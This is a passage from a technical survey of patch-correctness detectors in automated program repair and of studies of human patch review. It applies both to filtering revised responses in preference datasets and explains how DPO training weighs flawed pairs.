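*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) uses the developer's fix but generates no new tests. It runs the existing tests on the buggy program, the developer's version and the patched program, and infers each program's invariants, which are properties that held on every run, such as "x is never smaller than y". It treats properties shared by the buggy program and the developer's version as behaviour worth keeping, and properties found in the buggy program but not in the developer's version as signs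 of the bug. It rejects a patch that loses a property worth keeping or keeps a sign of the bug. If the patch does neither, a trained classifier compares the text of the three programs.

One example in the Invalidator paper is an optimisation routine that never stopped. The developer made it stop once its answer settled, while the repair tool Kali made it return after a single step. The step counter went up by varying amounts in the buggy and fixed programs, but always by one in Kali's version. This changed the inferred property, so Invalidator rejected the patch. Although Kali's counter still went up, Invalidator detected that the behaviour had changed, and in this case the change was a fault.

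On a set of 139 patches, Invalidator rejected 86 of the 109 overfitting patches and 3 of the 30 correct ones. RGT and ODS, a trained classifier, each rejected 70 overfitting patches and 5 correct ones. Together, the three detectors caught 107 of the 109 overfitting patches, which suggests that they detect different faults. But rejecting every patch that any of them flagged would also discard between 5 and 13 of the 30 correct patches, depending on how much their false rejections overlap.

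When no fix exists, a detector can compare the patched program with the buggy one. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, start from the idea that a correct patch should barely change what happens on tests that already passed, and should clearly change what happens on the tests that failed. Their detector, PATCH-SIM, records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch, and measures how far apart the two sequences are:

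distance = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer sequence)

If a test ran statements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 before the patch and only 1, 2 and 5 after it, the longest common subsequence has three statements, and the distance between the two runs is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the distance on any passing test is at least 0.25, or at least the average distance on the failing tests.

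Comparing how tests execute before and after a patch catches wrong patches that pass weak tests. In a charting library, one tool stopped a crash by making the drawing method return immediately, so that it drew nothing. The tests passed because they checked only that no error occurred. But the tests that had also passed before the patch used to execute the whole drawing routine and now skipped it, so the distance between their executions before and after the patch was large.

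PATCH-SIM also generates new inputs. Their correct outputs are unknown, so it labels each one pass or fail to match the original test with the most similar execution. With the new inputs, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches, up from 54 without them, and it kept all 29 correct patches in both cases.

PATCH-SIM kept all 29 correct patches, but the 95 per cent interval for its false-reject rate still extends to about 12 per cent. When Xiong and colleagues tried it on 194 patches written by developers, it rejected 16 (8 per cent). In ten of those cases, the patched program behaved almost exactly as before on the passing tests but used different statements, for example by calling another method that does the same job. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, later ran PATCH-SIM on 175 developer patches, and it rejected 65. PATCH-SIM penalises large changes, and developers make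 larger changes than repair tools do.

### Looking for faults that need no reference

Opad can reject some wrong patches without the correct output for any test input. It relies on the rule that a patch should not introduce a crash or a memory error, which holds for almost any program. It generates inputs, runs the program on them before and after the patch, and rejects the patch if a new crash or memory error appears.

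Most wrong patches don't cause crashes. Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad, which was designed for C, to Java by treating any new runtime error as a crash. With the same inputs as PATCH-SIM, the adapted version found none of the 110 incorrect patches, and with more inputs it found three.

Yang and colleagues generated far more tests and did somewhat better. On a set of 1,905 overfitting and 83 correct patches, Opad with EvoSuite's tests rejected 14 per cent of the overfitting patches and two of the correct ones. With Randoop's tests it rejected 18 per cent of each, which is no better than rejecting patches at random. It also rejected 14 per cent of developers' own patches with EvoSuite's tests and 21 per cent with Randoop's. The tests are generated from the buggy program and can contain its assumptions, so a patch that rightly changes one of those assumptions may trigger an error.

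### Learning what a correct patch looks like

A classifier can judge a patch from its text alone, which saves the time of running tests. ODS describes each patch by 202 features, such as whether a changed variable is local or global, and learns from labelled examples which combinations go with overfitting. Other classifiers learn from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from the code before and after the patch. LLM4PatchCorrect uses a larger language model, StarCoder-7B, as the classifier.

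Another approach uses a language model to score how predictable the patched code is, on the theory that correct code is more predictable. Yang and colleagues used these scores to rank the patches for each bug. In their new set of patches, the highest-ranked correct patch came about fourth out of ten on average, compared with sixth or seventh when they ranked patches by similarity to the buggy code.

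The similarity rankings are based on the assumption that a correct patch changes little. Yang and colleagues show how easily this assumption can fail by comparing two patches. The first replaces the condition of an if-statement with `false`, which alters a few characters, and the second deletes the statement and everything inside it. The two patched programs behave identically, but one similarity measure gives the first patch 0.83 and the second 0.34. Edit distance has the same weakness as a measure of what a text revision preserved.

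### When the patches come from a different tool

A learned detector may pick up patterns specific to the tools that generated its training patches. Yang and colleagues tested this with PraPR, a repair tool fast enough to try every patch in its search space. Most tools stop at the first patch that passes, so earlier collections contained few of the other passing patches.

ODS kept 216 patches from an older collection, of which 182 (84 per cent) were correct. It also kept 243 of PraPR's patches for the same version of the benchmark, but only 14 of those (6 per cent) were correct.

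Part of that drop came from the lower share of correct patches, which was 27 per cent in the older collection but under 4 per cent in PraPR's. Even with its old error rates, only about 34 per cent of the patches ODS accepted from PraPR would have been correct. The rest of the drop, from 34 to 6 per cent, came from higher error rates. ODS accepted 18 per cent of PraPR's overfitting patches, up from 5 per cent in the older collection, and 30 per cent of the correct ones, down from 73.

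PraPR typically swaps one variable, constant or method call for another of the same type, and most of the 202 features don't reflect such a swap. For one bug in the charting library, ODS accepted 23 of PraPR's 103 patches. Two were correct, and 11 only swapped one method call for another. ODS also rejected more than 40 per cent of developers' own fixes.

The text judges that Li and colleagues tested had a similar weakness when a different model wrote the errors. A detector, like an acceptance check, therefore needs retesting whenever the reviser changes.

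### Detectors against random selection

Researchers have usually tested detectors on patches gathered from many earlier studies, in which the tools ran for different lengths of time. Some added developers' patches to balance the numbers of correct and incorrect patches. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets chosen to reflect the mixture a developer would face. The first has 819 distinct patches, 129 of them correct, which ten traditional repair tools produced for 92 bugs, running for up to eight hours each. The second has 170 patches, 63 of them correct, from RepairLLaMA, a repair tool built on a language model.

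They also asked what a developer could achieve without any detector, by picking patches at random and inspecting them until a correct one turned up. If a bug has N patches, K of them correct, and the developer inspects n, the chance of finding at least one correct patch is:

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n patches out of N, so the fraction is the chance that every patch chosen is wrong. For one bug with ten patches, four of them correct, inspecting three gives an 83 per cent chance of finding a correct one, four gives 93 per cent and five gives 98 per cent. Williams and colleagues used the smallest number that gives at least a 95 per cent chance, which for this bug is five.

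For a detector, they counted all the wrong patches it had kept, plus one. A detector that rejected every correct patch for a bug lost automatically. They tested six detectors but dropped one that crashed on about half the patches in the larger set. For the other five, they compared the counts on the 45 bugs in that set with at least one correct patch. Random selection did as well as the detector or better on 71 to 96 per cent of the bugs. FIXCHECK, which runs extra tests, came off worst, at 43 of 45. The other four detectors had these results:

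| Detector | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches rejected | Bugs where random selection did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness score | 54% | 49% | 32 of 45 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 45% | 87% | 34 of 45 |
| Invalidator | 92% | 35% | 37 of 45 |
| Classifier trained on embeddings | 27% | 71% | 38 of 45 |

Invalidator rejected a much smaller share of wrong patches in the study by Williams and colleagues than in its own evaluation, where it rejected 79 per cent. Williams and colleagues write that they left out tools that need a human-written fix, but Invalidator needs one, and they do not explain what they gave it instead. They may therefore have tested a weakened version of the tool.

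The comparison also puts detectors at a disadvantage. Ties count in favour of random selection, and many bugs have so few patches that a tie is likely. More seriously, the count for a detector assumes that the developer inspects every wrong patch before reaching a correct one, while the count for random selection requires only a 95 per cent chance of reaching a correct one. In the earlier example of a bug with ten patches, a detector that rejected nothing would score seven against random selection's five, even though the developer would have the same ten patches to choose from in both cases.

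The averages are closer. Random selection needed 9.0 inspections per bug, compared with 8.5 for the naturalness score, 8.6 for Invalidator and 10.4 for LLM4PatchCorrect. The median was three for all four. The claim that "random selection is better" is therefore too strong, but the detectors saved developers little or no work on these bugs, which is a poor result after years of research.

LLM4PatchCorrect lost mostly because it rejected too many correct patches. It rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs, and the embedding classifier did so for 29.

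### What the best detector would leave in a dataset

A dataset builder wants most of the kept corrections to be right and can often accept losing some good ones, whereas a developer needs one correct patch for each bug.

LLM4PatchCorrect had the best overall scores on the larger set, where all five detectors could process 127 correct and 671 overfitting patches. It kept 45 per cent of the former and 13 per cent of the latter:

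| | Before | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 127 | 57 | 70 |
| Overfitting | 671 | 87 | 584 |
| Share correct | 16% | 40% | 11% |

Choosing 144 patches at random would have yielded about 23 correct ones, so by this measure the detector clearly helped. But three fifths of the patches it kept were wrong, and it discarded more correct patches than it kept. The loss was also uneven, because bugs whose correct patches all looked suspicious dropped out altogether. In a preference dataset, the same uneven loss could remove whole kinds of prompt.

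On RepairLLaMA's patches, LLM4PatchCorrect raised the share of correct patches only from 37 to 49 per cent. None of the five detectors did significantly better than chance on a measure that counts both kinds of error. The naturalness score rejected 23 per cent of the wrong patches in this set, compared with 49 per cent in the other. Williams and colleagues suggest that patches written by a language model look natural whether or not they work. This is worrying for preference data, where a language model writes all the corrections.

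Accuracy is a poor way to report such results. A detector that called every patch in the larger set overfitting would be right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for LLM4PatchCorrect. Williams and colleagues therefore propose a second baseline, a classifier that ignores the patch and answers "overfitting" with a fixed probability. Any useful detector should beat it on measures that count both overfitting patches missed and correct patches wrongly flagged.

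### Whether a newer detector escapes the criticism

In ComPass (2026), Zhang and colleagues tried to make a classifier less sensitive to how code is written. They used 18 rules that rewrite code without changing its meaning, such as turning a for-loop into a while-loop, and trained a language model to give the original and rewritten code similar embeddings. They then trained the model on labelled patches, and it reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier classifier they ran.

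The test set, however, has the features that Williams and colleagues warn about. It contains 1,169 correct patches and 1,105 overfitting ones, a far more even split than any repair tool produces. Developers wrote 965 of the correct patches and none of the overfitting ones. A classifier that could tell only whether a developer or a tool had written a patch, and labelled developers' patches correct and tools' patches overfitting, would reach 91 per cent accuracy, more than ComPass did. That doesn't prove ComPass works this way, but the experiment can't rule it out.

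The share of kept patches that are correct also depends on the mixture of correct and overfitting patches being filtered. ComPass kept about 88 per cent of the correct patches and 11 per cent of the overfitting ones, so 89 per cent of the patches it kept were correct. At the same rates, it would keep 112 of the 127 correct patches above and 76 of the 671 overfitting ones, so 60 per cent of those kept would be correct. This would be much better than LLM4PatchCorrect, if the rates held. When Zhang and colleagues tested ComPass on projects absent from its labelled training patches, accuracy fell to between 76 and 81 per cent. They did not test it on patches from a repair tool absent from the training data or compare it with random selection, so its advantage in practice is still uncertain.

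They also asked GPT-3.5 to classify the patches, and it reached only 62 per cent. It is an old model, and the prompt may have lowered its score, because the model had to fill in a field called "is_overfitting" with 0 for an overfitting patch and 1 for a genuine one, the reverse of what the name implies. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### Adapting the detectors to text

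Each family of detectors has a plausible counterpart for written corrections. The repair studies did not test these counterparts on prose, so any evidence for them comes from the text experiments in the previous sections.

| Detectors for code | Counterpart for a text correction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DiffTGen, RGT, PatchDiff | Ask the same questions of the correction and a reference answer, and compare the replies | Proposal; researchers have tested matching whole answers to a reference |
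| Invalidator | List what the correction must keep from the original and which errors must go | Tested in part, as checklists drafted from reference answers |
| PATCH-SIM | Check that unflagged claims survive and the flagged one changes | Proposal; RARR measured preservation, but by counting edits |
| Opad | Look for contradictions, wrong sums and broken formatting | Proposal as a detector |
| ODS, LLM4PatchCorrect, ComPass | Have a judge or reward model assess the correction | Tested, with large differences between judges and kinds of error |

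The question method would work like RGT. One model would write questions that the reference answer settles, a second would answer them using only the correction, and a third would compare the replies. In the paracetamol example, a question might be how many tablets the user can still take after the sachet. The pharmacist's full answer would subtract the sachet's dose, while the correction would imply that all eight tablets are safe. The questions have to come from the user's prompt and the reference, because a model given only the correction would have no basis for a question about a sachet. As with PatchDiff, a reviewer should check any pair with a mismatch.

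A text version of PATCH-SIM would need to compare meanings. If it compared wording, it would reject good paraphrases for the same reason that PATCH-SIM rejected developers' patches that reached the same result through different statements. It would also penalise thorough corrections, because a good revision may have to change nearly everything when the original answer rests on a mistaken premise.

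The counterpart of Opad, a check for self-contradiction, is probably the easiest to build. The original restaurant answer contradicted itself by giving the number in Paris as two and then as three, and a model could detect this without the table. But the invented North Ridge route and the missing sachet warning involve no contradiction, just as most wrong patches cause no crash. The check could remove some bad pairs with little effort, though passing it would be very weak evidence that a correction is right.

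### Choosing a detector for the errors that remain

How useful a detector is depends on how common the errors are. Repair tools produce mostly wrong patches, whereas a builder with a strong reviser and a decent acceptance check might have only one wrong correction in ten. Suppose there are 1,000 accepted corrections, 100 of them wrong, and the builder sends whatever the detector flags to human reviewers. Using the error rates that Williams and colleagues measured on code:

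| Detector's error rates | Corrections flagged | Wrong ones among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 582 | 87 | 15% |
| Invalidator | 107 | 35 | 33% |
| Random choice | 107 | about 11 | 10% |

A detector with LLM4PatchCorrect's rates would find most of the errors, but reviewers would have to read more than half the dataset. One with Invalidator's rates would miss 65 errors, but reviewers would find about three times as many errors per hour as they would by reading at random. LLM4PatchCorrect, the more aggressive detector, is better for cleaning up a dataset when most patches are wrong, while the more cautious Invalidator makes better use of limited review time when most corrections are right.

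The rates for text will differ, so the builder has to measure them on corrections from the actual reviser, in the proportions in which they occur. A balanced test set would be misleading, as it was for code. The sample should include some corrections that the detector did not flag, because any errors it missed are among them. The builder should also have reviewers read a random sample of the same size, because a detector that finds no more errors than random sampling does isn't worth running.

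## Organising human review of corrections

Automatic checks and detectors leave some corrections that only a person can judge. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they often disagree because they apply different standards. Repair researchers have measured both problems, mostly on code, and their results suggest how a dataset builder should organise the review.

### Five judgements on every patch

Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, had 35 professional developers judge 189 patches from eight repair tools. Each developer saw a patch beside the fix that the project's own developers had written, along with the source files and failing tests. They answered "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" to whether the patch and the fix were semantically equivalent, meaning that they would make the program behave the same way. The developers worked in seven groups of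 five, and everyone in a group judged the same patches, so each patch received five independent answers.

| Level of agreement | Incorrect | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same answer | 95 | 23 | 118 |
| Same answer, ignoring "I don't know" | 132 | 23 | 155 |
| A majority gave the same answer | 152 | 35 | 187 |

Each row includes the patches in the rows above it. The developers agreed completely on 62 per cent of the patches, even though they could see the right answer. Reviewers of preference data often have no such reference.

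Reviewers agreed less on the patches that seemed right. Of the 35 patches that a majority called correct, 12 (34 per cent) had at least one reviewer who called them incorrect. Of the 152 that a majority called incorrect, only 20 (13 per cent) had a reviewer who called them correct. One overlooked difference is enough to make a patch wrong, so it is easier to be sure that a patch has a fault than that it has none. Most corrections in a preference dataset should be right after filtering, so reviewers may disagree about them more often than the overall figure suggests.

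Some of the disagreement came from slips. Le and colleagues later emailed 11 developers who had differed from the majority and invited them to look at the patch again, without telling them that they had been outvoted. Eight replied, and five changed their answer to match the majority. An invitation to look again is a hint that something is wrong, but a second look takes little effort and can settle a disagreement.

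Researchers who built repair tools had already labelled the same patches, and their labels matched the panel's majority on 89 per cent of them. But the researchers were more lenient than the panel, which rejected 10 of the 43 patches they had called correct and accepted only 2 of the 135 they had called incorrect. They had an interest in the results because some of the patches came from their own tools. By the same reasoning, the people who wrote a reviser's instructions should not have the final say on its corrections.

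The panel could also be wrong. None of the 35 developers had written the original code, and Wu and colleagues point out that the panel's consensus is an outside opinion on an unwritten specification.

This kind of review also takes a lot of time. The developers spent up to an hour each, or about 11 minutes of their combined time per patch. At that rate, reviewing the 29,000 CLAIR pairs would take more than 5,000 hours. Most builders have time to review only a sample, plus whatever their detectors flag.

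### Agreeing on what counts as correct

Le and colleagues asked a narrow question, and reviewers agree much less when they have to decide for themselves what a good fix requires. Shi, Wei and colleagues studied this at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025). Three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs. Every patch had passed the test that exposed its bug. Each rater read the bug report and the developer's fix, wrote a rubric for a valid fix, and marked every patch valid or invalid.

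Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.31. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa is used for two raters and Fleiss's for three or more. If raters accept half of all items, any two of them will agree half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.31 then means two raters agree on about 66 per cent of items.

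Kappa also depends on how common acceptable items are. Two raters who each accept 90 per cent of items would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so agreeing on 90 per cent gives a kappa of 0.44. A builder whose corrections are mostly right should report the raw agreement alongside kappa, because a low kappa may make the agreement look worse than it is.

The three raters then judged the same patches again, each using a colleague's rubric. Changing the rubric altered the verdicts more than changing the rater did. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the same rater using two different rubrics, and between 0.53 and 0.84 for two raters using the same rubric.

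After going through their disagreements, the researchers settled on a rubric template with the cause of the bug, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new raters used these rubrics on the same 52 patches and reached a kappa of 0.66. This figure may be slightly high, because the researchers had learned what to clarify from the same patches. On a larger set of 115 patches for 48 bugs, Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, was 0.60, and the raters were unanimous on 81 patches.

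Of the 34 disputed patches in the larger set, only two involved a disagreement about whether the code worked. In 15 cases a rater had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. Nine disputes were about whether to accept unnecessary changes, and eight came from unclear or conflicting wording.

Annotation guidelines for preference data have similar gaps. *HelpSteer2* (2024), for example, had to clarify during annotation whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Until someone settles such questions, two careful annotators can give different ratings without either making a mistake.

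### Drafting rubrics with a model

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes time, so Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft them from the bug report and the developer's fix. Reviewers edited 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit was 14 per cent of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite.

Reviewers mostly deleted material from the drafts. Thirty-one drafts contained unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. Ten required the developer's particular solution, and nine contained errors, including wrong explanations of the bug. Reviewers added material to only three. The other drafts may still have been incomplete, because people find it easier to delete a bad requirement than to notice a missing one.

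Gemini then used the rubrics to judge the 115 patches. It accepted 66 per cent of the patches that the human raters had finally agreed were valid when it used the unedited drafts, and 93 per cent when it used the edited rubrics. The share of its accepted patches that were valid rose only from 60 to 65 per cent. Editing therefore helped Gemini accept valid patches much more than it helped it reject invalid ones.

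Cohen's kappa between the model and the human consensus was 0.75 on the 81 unanimous patches but 0.57 on all 115. The published counts show where the difference arose:

| Human verdict before discussion | Patches finally judged invalid | Wrongly accepted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 46 | 8 (17%) |
| Disputed | 25 | 14 (56%) |

A judge that looks reliable on clear cases may be little use on disputed ones, where a builder most wants help. *HelpSteer2* applied a two-point threshold for disagreement when deciding which annotations to keep. This reduces noise, as intended, but a judge tested only on the items that were kept would probably look more reliable than it is.

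### Separating wrong answers from poor ones

One of the rubrics that Shi and colleagues publish is for a bug in which the program read a variable before setting its value. The rubric requires a patch to set the right value and to use a particular C++ style to do it. A patch that set the value in another way could fix the bug and still count as invalid.

When the Google researchers ran the judge on 504 patches that had passed the bug's test, it rejected 219 of them, or 43 per cent. About 61 per cent of the rejections were for violating specific requirements in the rubric, many of which concerned style, design or performance, so the rejection rate should not be read as the share of patches that didn't work.

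Open-source maintainers apply an even broader standard, because they have to maintain the code they accept. In one experiment, four active maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not do what the task required, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor.

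The researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers, who did not know who had written each patch, accepted only 68 per cent of the human ones. To allow for this strictness, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. The adjusted rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the test pass rates, compared with about 35 points before adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

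Without the human patches as a control, every rejection would have looked like a fault in the AI's work. But 47 patches give only a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent interval of about 54 to 80 per cent, and the study's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections were probably minor.

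Recording the reasons for rejection also revealed a difference between models with similar acceptance rates. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were due only to poor code quality, whereas the older model's patches had failed the tests. This difference matters for a preference dataset because training on a clumsy but correct answer teaches a model something different from training on an incorrect one.

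The researchers do not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks and might have recognised some of the old human patches. The sample covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The researchers still consider benchmarks useful, and say they have only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

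### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Dividing by 0.68 allows for good patches that reviewers reject. It doesn't allow for bad ones that they accept. A builder can measure both by adding items whose quality is already known. Let f and g be the reviewers' false-accept and false-reject rates on these items, and A the share of ordinary items that they accept. The estimated share of ordinary items that are correct is:

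(A − f) / (1 − g − f)

Suppose reviewers accept 80 per cent of a sample of corrections, and in a separate check accept 90 per cent of known-good items and 20 per cent of known-bad ones. The estimated share of good corrections in the sample is then (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 86 per cent. The maintainer study's method would divide 80 by 90 and give 89 per cent.

There have to be many known items, and they have to be about as hard to judge as the real ones, as in a trial of an acceptance check.

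### When people trust a wrong suggestion

Reviewers who see a finished answer may have trouble imagining a different one. In a 2014 study, *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 students, engineers and crowdworkers to fix five real bugs. For each bug, participants saw either the name of the faulty method or one of two machine-written patches. Both patches passed the tests, but developers and students in an earlier survey had found one more acceptable.

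Participants who knew only the bug's location submitted correct fixes 48 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for those given the better-rated patch and 33 per cent for those given the worse-rated one. The difference between 48 and 33 per cent was not statistically significant after adjusting for the bugs and the participants' backgrounds (p = 0.09). The ratings were also an imperfect guide to correctness. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) note in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* that the better-rated patch actually fixed the bug in only three of the five cases.

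Cambronero and colleagues told two groups of developers which line of a C program was defective. They also gave one group five patches that passed the tests, exactly one of which was correct. That group did not produce more correct fixes than the other. A builder who shows reviewers several candidate corrections should not assume that the reviewers will find the correct one.

In *Program Repair*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students whether the patches they had been shown were correct. The students recognised 21 of 23 correct patches but only 5 of 21 incorrect ones, even though they spent longer on the incorrect patches (10.3 minutes on average, against 7.3 for the correct ones).

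By the formula above, these rates make such a review a poor measure of how many items are correct. Reviewers who accept 91 per cent of correct items and 76 per cent of incorrect ones would accept 85 per cent of a sample in which 60 per cent were correct, and 88 per cent of one in which 80 per cent were correct. A three-point difference would be easy to miss, or to produce by accident.

The students also submitted their own fixes. When they had a correct patch to consult, 28 of 31 fixes (90 per cent) were correct, compared with 23 per cent when the patch was incorrect. Some of that gap may be due to differences in the bugs' difficulty, because the bugs that the repair tools failed to fix could also have been harder for people.

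Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, avoided this problem by choosing nine bugs for which repair tools had produced both a correct patch and an overfitting one. They call the overfitting patches deceptive. Forty student developers, with a median of six years' programming experience, each worked on four bugs. The students did not know whether a suggestion was correct or whether a person had written it.

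When the suggestion was correct, 93.3 per cent of participants succeeded, but when it was deceptive, 67.5 per cent submitted an overfitting patch. The researchers found no evidence that more experienced participants were better at spotting deceptive suggestions. Participants rated those suggestions lower in quality, though, so many seem to have had doubts and used them anyway. A review form that records only acceptance or rejection would not capture those doubts.

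Presenting the patches differently can reduce the harm. In another experiment, developers repaired 62.5 per cent more bugs with a plugin that let them filter the suggested patches interactively. Even when every suggested patch was wrong, their performance did not fall significantly.

All these participants were fixing or reviewing code, and most could run tests. Fluent but wrong prose probably misleads reviewers at least as easily, but these experiments did not measure that.

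### What reviewers know about a response

Being told where an answer came from can change people's choices. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed participants two patches for each of four security flaws, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked them to choose one. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them choose again.

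Participants switched from their chosen patch in 32 of 186 cases (17 per cent) when told that it came from a model, and in 12 of 186 (6 per cent) when told that it came from a person. Most of the 93 participants in this analysis were master's students. The 14 professionals switched equally often under both labels, but only four times in total, which is too few to show that the label does not affect professionals.

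More than 70 per cent of the participants' explanations for their second choice did not mention who had written the patch, so a builder cannot rely on reviewers' comments to reveal this bias. In preference data, the word "revised" might push people in the opposite direction, because it implies that someone has already improved the answer. If the label is hidden, the builder does not have to guess which way it would sway reviewers.

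At the end, 86 per cent of participants agreed that readability had affected their decisions, and 82 per cent said the same of code comments. Participants were also more likely to choose a patch if they felt they understood how it fixed the flaw. That preference is sensible when both patches are correct, but a wrong patch can also come with a clear explanation.

The professionals mentioned readability more often than security when explaining their first choices, while students did the reverse. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because they knew both patches had passed their tests. If so, telling reviewers that a correction has passed its acceptance check may discourage them from looking for errors the check missed.

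Splitting the work between people offers some further protection. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), which drew on more than 7,000 annotators, one group wrote feedback on a response and separate groups used it to edit the response. The edited answer still needs a reviewer who did neither, because an editor can follow the feedback perfectly and add a new mistake.

### A review protocol

The steps below combine these findings. Researchers have tested several of the parts, mostly on code, but the whole procedure is a proposal.

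1. **Write the rubric before anyone sees the corrections.** Someone who knows the subject works from the prompt and trusted sources, and lists what a correct answer must contain for this user. Matters of style and clarity go in a separate part. A second person then deletes any requirement that merely describes the reference answer and looks for important ones that are missing. The team can try out the wording on a few varied corrections, provided that it leaves those out of the real review.

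2. **Hide which response is the revision.** Reviewers see the two responses in random order, with similar formatting and no scores from judges or detectors. They mark each response against the rubric before saying which is better. To expose lost or invented material, the form can list the claims that appear in only one response, without identifying the original. Reviewers should form a view of their own before they see any automated analysis, as the engineers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

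3. **Mix in items of known quality.** The builder can choose these by the same rules as for testing an acceptance check, and take the known-bad ones from the reviser's real errors that a held-out check exposed. Reviewers may know that such items exist, but not which ones they are.

4. **Allow "unresolved" as an answer.** In the study by Le and colleagues, developers chose "I don't know" 44 times. For 37 patches, this was the only thing that prevented unanimity, and in every case the other reviewers called the patch incorrect. Doubt can therefore be a useful warning. Sometimes the requirements themselves don't settle the matter, as with the 51 of 77 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu left uncertain. Reviewers should note whether they lack knowledge, which another person might supply, or the prompt is ambiguous.

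5. **Have two people review each item and a third settle disagreements.** Before the third person steps in, both reviewers look again without learning the other's answer, which should catch simple oversights. The adjudicator then checks the disputed point against a source instead of casting a deciding vote. If the rubric turns out to be unclear, the team rewrites it and returns to earlier items that the change affects. The original answers stay on file, because agreement reached after discussion says little about how reliable the reviewers were beforehand.

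Discussion can resolve many disagreements between reviewers. In Tao and colleagues' debugging experiment, three evaluators checked 337 fixes and at first agreed on 283. After clearing up misunderstandings about what the code did, they judged the fixes again and agreed on 326.

In the paracetamol example, the form would record that the original answer allowed six doses a day but counted the sachet as one of them, while the revision allowed four and left out the sachet.

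| Item | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps this user within 4,000 mg a day | No | No |
| Gives the right limit for tablets alone | No | Yes |
| Says to count the sachet | Yes | No |
| Quality: clear and easy to follow | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer could reasonably prefer the revision because it would lead to a smaller overdose, and still mark it incorrect. If the form asked only which answer was better, the dataset would contain a defensible label but no record that the chosen response was unsafe.

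## How wrong corrections affect training, and which pairs to keep

Direct preference training trains a model on the difference between the two responses in a pair, so a wrong correction can be useful and a right one can do harm, depending on the response it is paired with.

### What the training loss rewards

Most developers who train directly on pairs use direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant of it. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for one pair is:

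loss = −log σ(m)

m = β × [log(π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)) − log(π(r | x) / π₀(r | x))]

- x is the prompt, c the chosen response and r the rejected one.
- π(c | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen response, and π₀(c | x) is the probability it gave before training. The terms with r are the same for the rejected response.
- β is a small positive constant, commonly 0.1 or less. The smaller it is, the further the model has to move from its starting point to reach a given margin.
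- m is the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.
- σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) turns the margin into a probability that the chosen response is better.

Before training, m is 0, σ(m) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one raises m to 0.14 and lowers the loss to 0.63. Each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to 1 − σ(m), so a pair that the model already ranks confidently in the labeled order has little effect, while one whose label contradicts the model's ranking has the most.

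In the Everest example, the two responses share most of their words. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the shared opening words cancel out when the two responses are compared. That leaves the changed year, the invented sentence about the North Ridge, and small effects on the words around them. Training can lower the loss by making either "1953" or the North Ridge sentence more likely, and the formula does not distinguish the repair from the new error. The sentence may have the larger effect, because it has more tokens.

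Under the formula, three kinds of flawed pair affect training differently. An inverted pair moves the model from a right answer towards a wrong one. A wrong correction can still be the better response, as with the paracetamol revision that leads to a smaller overdose. Training on that pair moves the model in a useful direction but also teaches it to omit the sachet warning. If both responses are equally good and differ only in style, the model learns the style.

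### Random and concentrated errors

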